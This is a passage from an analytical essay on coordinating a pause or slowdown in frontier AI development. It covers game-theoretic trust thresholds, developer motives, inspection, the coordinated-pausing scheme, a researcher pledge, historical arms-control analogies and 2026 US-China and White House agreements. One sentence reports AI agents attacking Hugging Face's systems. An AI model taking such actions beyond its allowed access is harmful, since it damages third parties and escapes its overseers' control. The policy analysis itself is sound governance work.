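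Frightened developers therefore still need to trust each other. If q is the chance that the rival keeps the pact, restraint is the better choice when

q > 0.4W / (0.15D + 0.075W).

The developer with D at 500 needs to be at least 48% sure that its rival will keep its word. With D at 300 it would need to be 76% sure, and with D at 1,000 only 25%. Two companies that are both terrified of AI will therefore race if each gives the other a 40% chance of keeping its word, unless they are more frightened than the developer in the table.

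Anyone who would refuse a gamble with a 70% chance of the whole prize and a 30% chance of catastrophe has a D of more than 2.2 times W. Most people who run AI companies would probably refuse that gamble if they believed the figures, so this is not an extreme level of fear. If racing raised the risk only from 5% to 8%, though, D would have to be almost 15 times W, and a developer willing to run a 7% risk of catastrophe for the prize would cheat. The outcome of the game can therefore depend as much on how dangerous developers believe haste is as on what they want.

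The example also assumes that the developers choose only once. In practice, a company that caught its rival cheating could soon start racing too, and fear of that response helps keep developers in a pact. That fear helps much less near the end of the race, when a lead of a few weeks might decide who wins.

### What each motive does to the pact

People who mainly want money are likelier to cheat because they doubt the danger than because they would risk their lives for a bigger share. Inspections can change their choice without changing their minds. Suppose inspectors have a chance v of catching a cheat early enough for the other developer to start racing too. The cheat's expected payoff falls to (0.8 − 0.4v)W − 0.2D, and keeping the pact is better when

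0.15D > (0.325 − 0.4v)W.

If D equals W, a 44% chance of early detection is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Above 81%, even a developer that doesn't mind a catastrophe keeps the pact, because if caught cheating it would get only half of a prize that a catastrophe is now more likely to destroy. Inspections also help developers that fear a catastrophe, by reducing how much they need to trust their rival. When D is 500, a 50% chance of early detection lowers the trust needed from 48% to 24%.

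A developer that fears its rival is less likely to keep a pact than one that only wants money. Suppose a rival's victory would hurt a developer as much as its own victory would please it, as Musk seems to have felt about DeepMind. If each side has an even chance of winning everything after the delay, the developer will keep its word only if D exceeds 5.3 times W. If the pact instead guarantees each side half of the benefits regardless of who finishes first, neither can lose outright, and the threshold returns to 2.2 times W. A promise to share the results would therefore do more to keep this developer in the pact than it would for a company that only wanted money.

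The two sides are seldom equal, and a pact that preserves their ranking favors the leader. If one developer has a 70% chance of winning whether both race or both go slowly, it keeps the pact when D is more than 0.9 times W. The other, with a 30% chance, keeps it only when D is more than 3.4 times W. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that Chinese companies might sign anyway, because a few extra weeks between models would hurt them less than an American leader, especially if the agreement still let them catch up. That could work, but terms that let Chinese companies catch up can also make the American leader less willing to take part. In the example, if the weaker side draws level under the pact, the leader keeps it only when D is more than 2.2 times W, up from 0.9.

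People who hope AI will cure them have no reason to break a pact just to see one company win, because the medicine works whichever company develops it. They object to the length of a delay and want to know when it will end, as do investors. People who fear losing control of AI would worry about restarting on a fixed date if the safety work was unfinished. A pact that expires on a set date unless its members renew it would give patients and investors an expected end date and give those who fear losing control a way to extend the delay, though anyone who wanted more time would have to persuade the members to renew.

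The table applies this to people whose conduct gives some clue to their motives. Its entries are guesses, and most of these people have more than one motive.

| Main motive | Who may have it | Would they sign? | Would they cheat? | What would bring them in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Shareholders, chip makers | If the pact binds every competitor | If they expected to get away with it | Inspections, fines, antitrust cover |
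| Fear of a rival | The Trump administration, Musk | If they could watch the rival | If they suspected the rival of cheating | Inspections, shared benefits |
| Fear of losing control | Many of the laboratory staff who signed the July letter | Yes | If the pact seemed to be collapsing | Proof that others comply, a restart tied to safety |
| Hope of a cure | Patients, longevity enthusiasts | If the delay was short | They control no models | An end date, exemptions for medical AI |
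| Curiosity | Some researchers | If interesting work remained | A few, privately | Access to existing models |
| A duty to progress | Andreessen, followers of e/acc | No | By funding developers outside the pact | Strong evidence that a system would kill people |

Liability would give profit-seeking companies a reason to prevent only certain harms. A company that has to pay when its AI agents break into somebody's servers will take more care. But the prospect of damages won't deter it from risking a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to sue, or one that costs far more than the company owns. Fines for breaking the pact itself are more useful, because a court can collect them before anything goes wrong.

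Even companies that want to delay may break competition law if they agree with competitors to hold back their products. Amodei wants the American government to give frontier developers a waiver. According to The Times of Israel, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, replied that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology while protected by a waiver. Gomez competes with those companies, but his worry is reasonable. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before dealing with safety. That is true of its own precautions but less clearly true of a joint limit on training. Yandle's advice to look at the details applies here too. Companies that want a waiver for safety should accept one that covers only the pace of training and has public terms, while companies that want a cartel will ask for room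 to discuss prices and release dates.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

Most proposals for a coordinated delay try to supply the missing trust. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a scheme in which a pause begins only when somebody finds a dangerous model:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons.
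2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure, from the company itself, from a public notice or from a third party. They then pause their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers isolate the model, find out why it failed and add safeguards.
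5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions, which suit developers with different motives. The first and mildest is voluntary and relies on public pressure, so it would work only on companies that are already afraid or care a lot about their reputation. In the second, the developers sign an agreement with each other. In the third, a single auditor tests everyone's models and tells everyone when one fails, which provides the verification that rivals need. This may also ease the problem with competition law, because the companies no longer have to deal with each other directly. The fourth legally requires tests and pauses, and it is the only version that would bind a developer that sees no danger.

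Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts gave up nothing by agreeing. It is harder to say which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous, and the paper leaves that open, along with how similar two models must be for work on both to stop. A company four months behind the leader would have a strong motive to say that its own model was quite different.

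The scheme also gives developers a reason to test their models less thoroughly, since failing a test would force them to stop. The third step reduces this temptation, because a developer that reports a failure knows that its rivals have to stop too. If the scheme had been in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, every frontier developer with a similar model would have had to pause, but instead each company decided for itself whether to do so.

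### A pledge that takes effect only if others join

Researchers could also try to coordinate without their employers. A forum post from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes a pledge for employees of the frontier developers. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier developer signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The pledge is modeled on a decision by biologists to give up work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells.

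First, a survey would ask researchers whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what puts them off. Second, if enough were willing, a secure website would collect signatures under real names and check where each person worked. Until the condition was met, the site would publish only a count for each company, with the company's name hidden. It would then reveal the signers. The developers on the provisional list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

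This is well designed for an assurance game. Someone who would stop if others did can sign without any risk of stopping alone, and the rising counts show everyone how close they are. But a promise that requires nothing until the condition is met is weak evidence of sincerity, and some signers might change their minds once it is met. According to the post, nobody has a completely safe way to check an employee's work address without alerting the employer. Researchers on H-1B visas would have only 60 days to find another sponsor if they lost their jobs, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal.

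The pledge takes effect only if enough staff join at even the least willing company. Only 18 people from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the staff letter of July 2026. Even if those 18 had been split equally among xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the number required from each company, N, could have been no higher than six, and losing six people would not slow any of them down. The letter also asked for much less than the pledge does, though the count may be low partly because few people in China saw it. One commenter calculated that less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would need people at xAI to join.

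Strikes work only while the employer needs the strikers. Another worry in the comments was that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, and the post's author agreed that researchers might soon be unable to have a major effect. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. A laboratory whose models can do the research on their own would lose little if a few hundred people left for three months.

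### Evaluators, chips and automated research

Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, with offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Times of Israel. This wouldn't delay anything by itself, but the evaluators could help a pact, mainly by acting as inspectors. They wouldn't have to catch every violation, since in the example a 44% chance of early detection was enough for a developer with equal stakes in the prize and the catastrophe. But they would have to be free to warn the other companies, which a developer with trade secrets won't like. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution points out that until companies publish firm commitments, such an arrangement is voluntary and under the companies' control. A company could therefore remove the inspectors just when it was tempted to cheat.

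Limits on computing power are easier to check from outside, because advanced chips come from very few factories and large data centres are hard to hide. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that governments could restrict the power and water that data centres use, although she regards a coordinated slowdown as "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world. Governments would have to lower a cap on chips repeatedly, because developers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of them.

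A limit on automated AI research would more directly address what frightens people like Amodei, but compliance would be much harder to check because the work happens inside the company, on the same chips that serve customers. Amodei's proposed law would require a waiting period before a company could use a new model to help build the next one, which at least gives an evaluator two dates to compare. The law would also have to define "help". If Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, a strict ban would stop ordinary engineering, and a loose one would let the company describe almost anything as ordinary engineering.

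Governments can already delay a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that officials made OpenAI put off the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use the models and didn't stop either company from training new ones. But they show that a profitable company will accept a delay when the law requires one.

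### Restraint in other fields

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create dangerous bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. About 150 people met at Asilomar the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

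The motives of the people at Asilomar made a pause fairly easy. They were curious and wanted to get back to work, and they hoped that making their own rules would keep politicians from imposing worse ones. The pause was likely to end with a meeting held within a year. There was no product to sell yet, and most American biologists depended on government grants, which they could lose by breaking the rules. Compliance became less reliable once scientists were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a San Francisco team, racing a Harvard group to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the results. Frontier AI in 2026 is much more like the insulin race than like Asilomar.

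American and Soviet leaders were much more intense rivals and much more afraid, yet at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks they agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences and freeze the number of missile launchers for five years. Neither side trusted the other, but each could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers and the United States with more warheads and bombers, so each government could tell its generals that it hadn't lost. These terms were more balanced than *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests. It argues that the Soviets, who were slightly behind when the talks began, accepted a small American advantage because they might have lost an unlimited race badly.

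The freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellite images could not show. The United States was already fitting several to each, and the Soviet Union soon followed. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. An AI pact between rivals could likewise fail to stop the race if it capped chips, which inspectors can count, but let companies keep competing on algorithms.

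The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972 and eventually joined by more than a hundred countries, failed to restrain the Soviet Union. It banned the development of germ weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

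Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although the United States gave up its own germ weapons starting in 1969. If they did, they were in an assurance game with no assurance that the other side was complying. Others may simply have wanted a weapon that their enemy lacked. Inspections would have helped in either case, by reassuring officials who suspected cheating and exposing those who wanted an advantage.

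People have also left valuable technologies alone without any treaty. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mentions human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). It counts demands that developers show a technology is safe before continuing as a kind of slowdown, even when nobody wants slowness for its own sake. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no rival country rushed to overtake him.

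These examples are good evidence that people don't always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence that AI could be delayed, because few people who could have cloned a human being wanted to. A cloned child would take twenty years to grow up and would earn nothing for the laboratory. A country that edited its embryos would wait just as long for an advantage, and many of its citizens would be disgusted. AI companies already have customers, and their investors expect growth next quarter. In the terms of the two-developer example, W was small for cloning and is enormous for AI, so the same restraint would require far more fear or far better inspection.

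### The agreements of autumn 2026

In his September essay Amodei arranged possible international agreements from the easiest to the hardest, as The Times of Israel reports:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Tests of new models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.
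4. Full pacing, or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

Motives help explain this order. A government that gives up AI-made germ weapons loses no revenue and very little power. Tests would delay products a little and reveal something about them. Under a speed limit, countries would give up part of what they are competing for. Amodei tries to make this acceptable by comparing it to caps on missiles, which left each country with its deterrent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country with half as many missiles as it would like can still deter an attack, whereas a country that finishes second in AI might have no deterrent if a lead is as decisive as Amodei fears.

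On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX had meanwhile agreed to a much milder White House accord, under which the companies regulate themselves. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report by Mediafax based on Reuters, lists the deadlines that the companies accepted at a later meeting. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board must have met to review compliance.

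None of these duties limits the pace of development. Nvidia, whose chief executive wanted the industry to move as fast as it could, signed alongside Anthropic, which wanted it to slow down. Both could sign because the accord required neither to give up much. The accord may still matter later, since auditors who know each company's systems could become the inspectors for a stricter pact. Outsiders can also use the deadlines to check early whether the companies keep promises that nobody can enforce, although these promises are easy to keep.

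Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue during economic talks in the United States in September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents, and the talks left out export controls on chips. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but they used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese government as calling it an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November".

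On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a step towards the second kind of agreement on Amodei's list, but comparing methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them. A week later, public statements still left it unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

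Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that a human being must always take part in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was vaguer, referring to human control of AI but not to particular limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The report adds that Xi reached a similar understanding with Joe Biden about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Leaders seldom want to hand their wars over to a machine anyway, so the promise requires them to give up little and is not evidence of whether they would slow AI development.

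It is less clear whether the officials held the exchange they had promised for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, says that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th and that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent had led the September round. This is evidence that the meeting was planned, but it should not be counted as held until one of the governments gives an account of it. The conversation in Shenzhen might satisfy the looser American wording, though a summit where two presidents discuss AI among many other topics is a poor substitute for a day of talks between specialists.

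Both governments' conduct that month suggests they wanted to avoid accidents while continuing to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. If he believed that, he had reason to think the United States could delay for a few months at little risk, unless Chinese developers could make up for worse chips with better software. He did not say so publicly, which suggests that the US government wants the lead for its own sake as well as for protection.

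China's motives in the talks may have had as much to do with chips as with safety. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thought Beijing needed to stop the spiral of export controls and that it saw Trump as its best hope of doing so. Access to chips is therefore the inducement most likely to bring China into a real delay. But the September talks left it out, and an American government that wants above all to stay ahead would be very reluctant to offer it.

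Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. There they could name the people who will staff the incident channel and list the events that oblige them to use it. Each could learn something about the other this way without giving up any chips or slowing any laboratory. A government that reported one of its own accidents through the channel would be accepting embarrassment to earn the other's trust.
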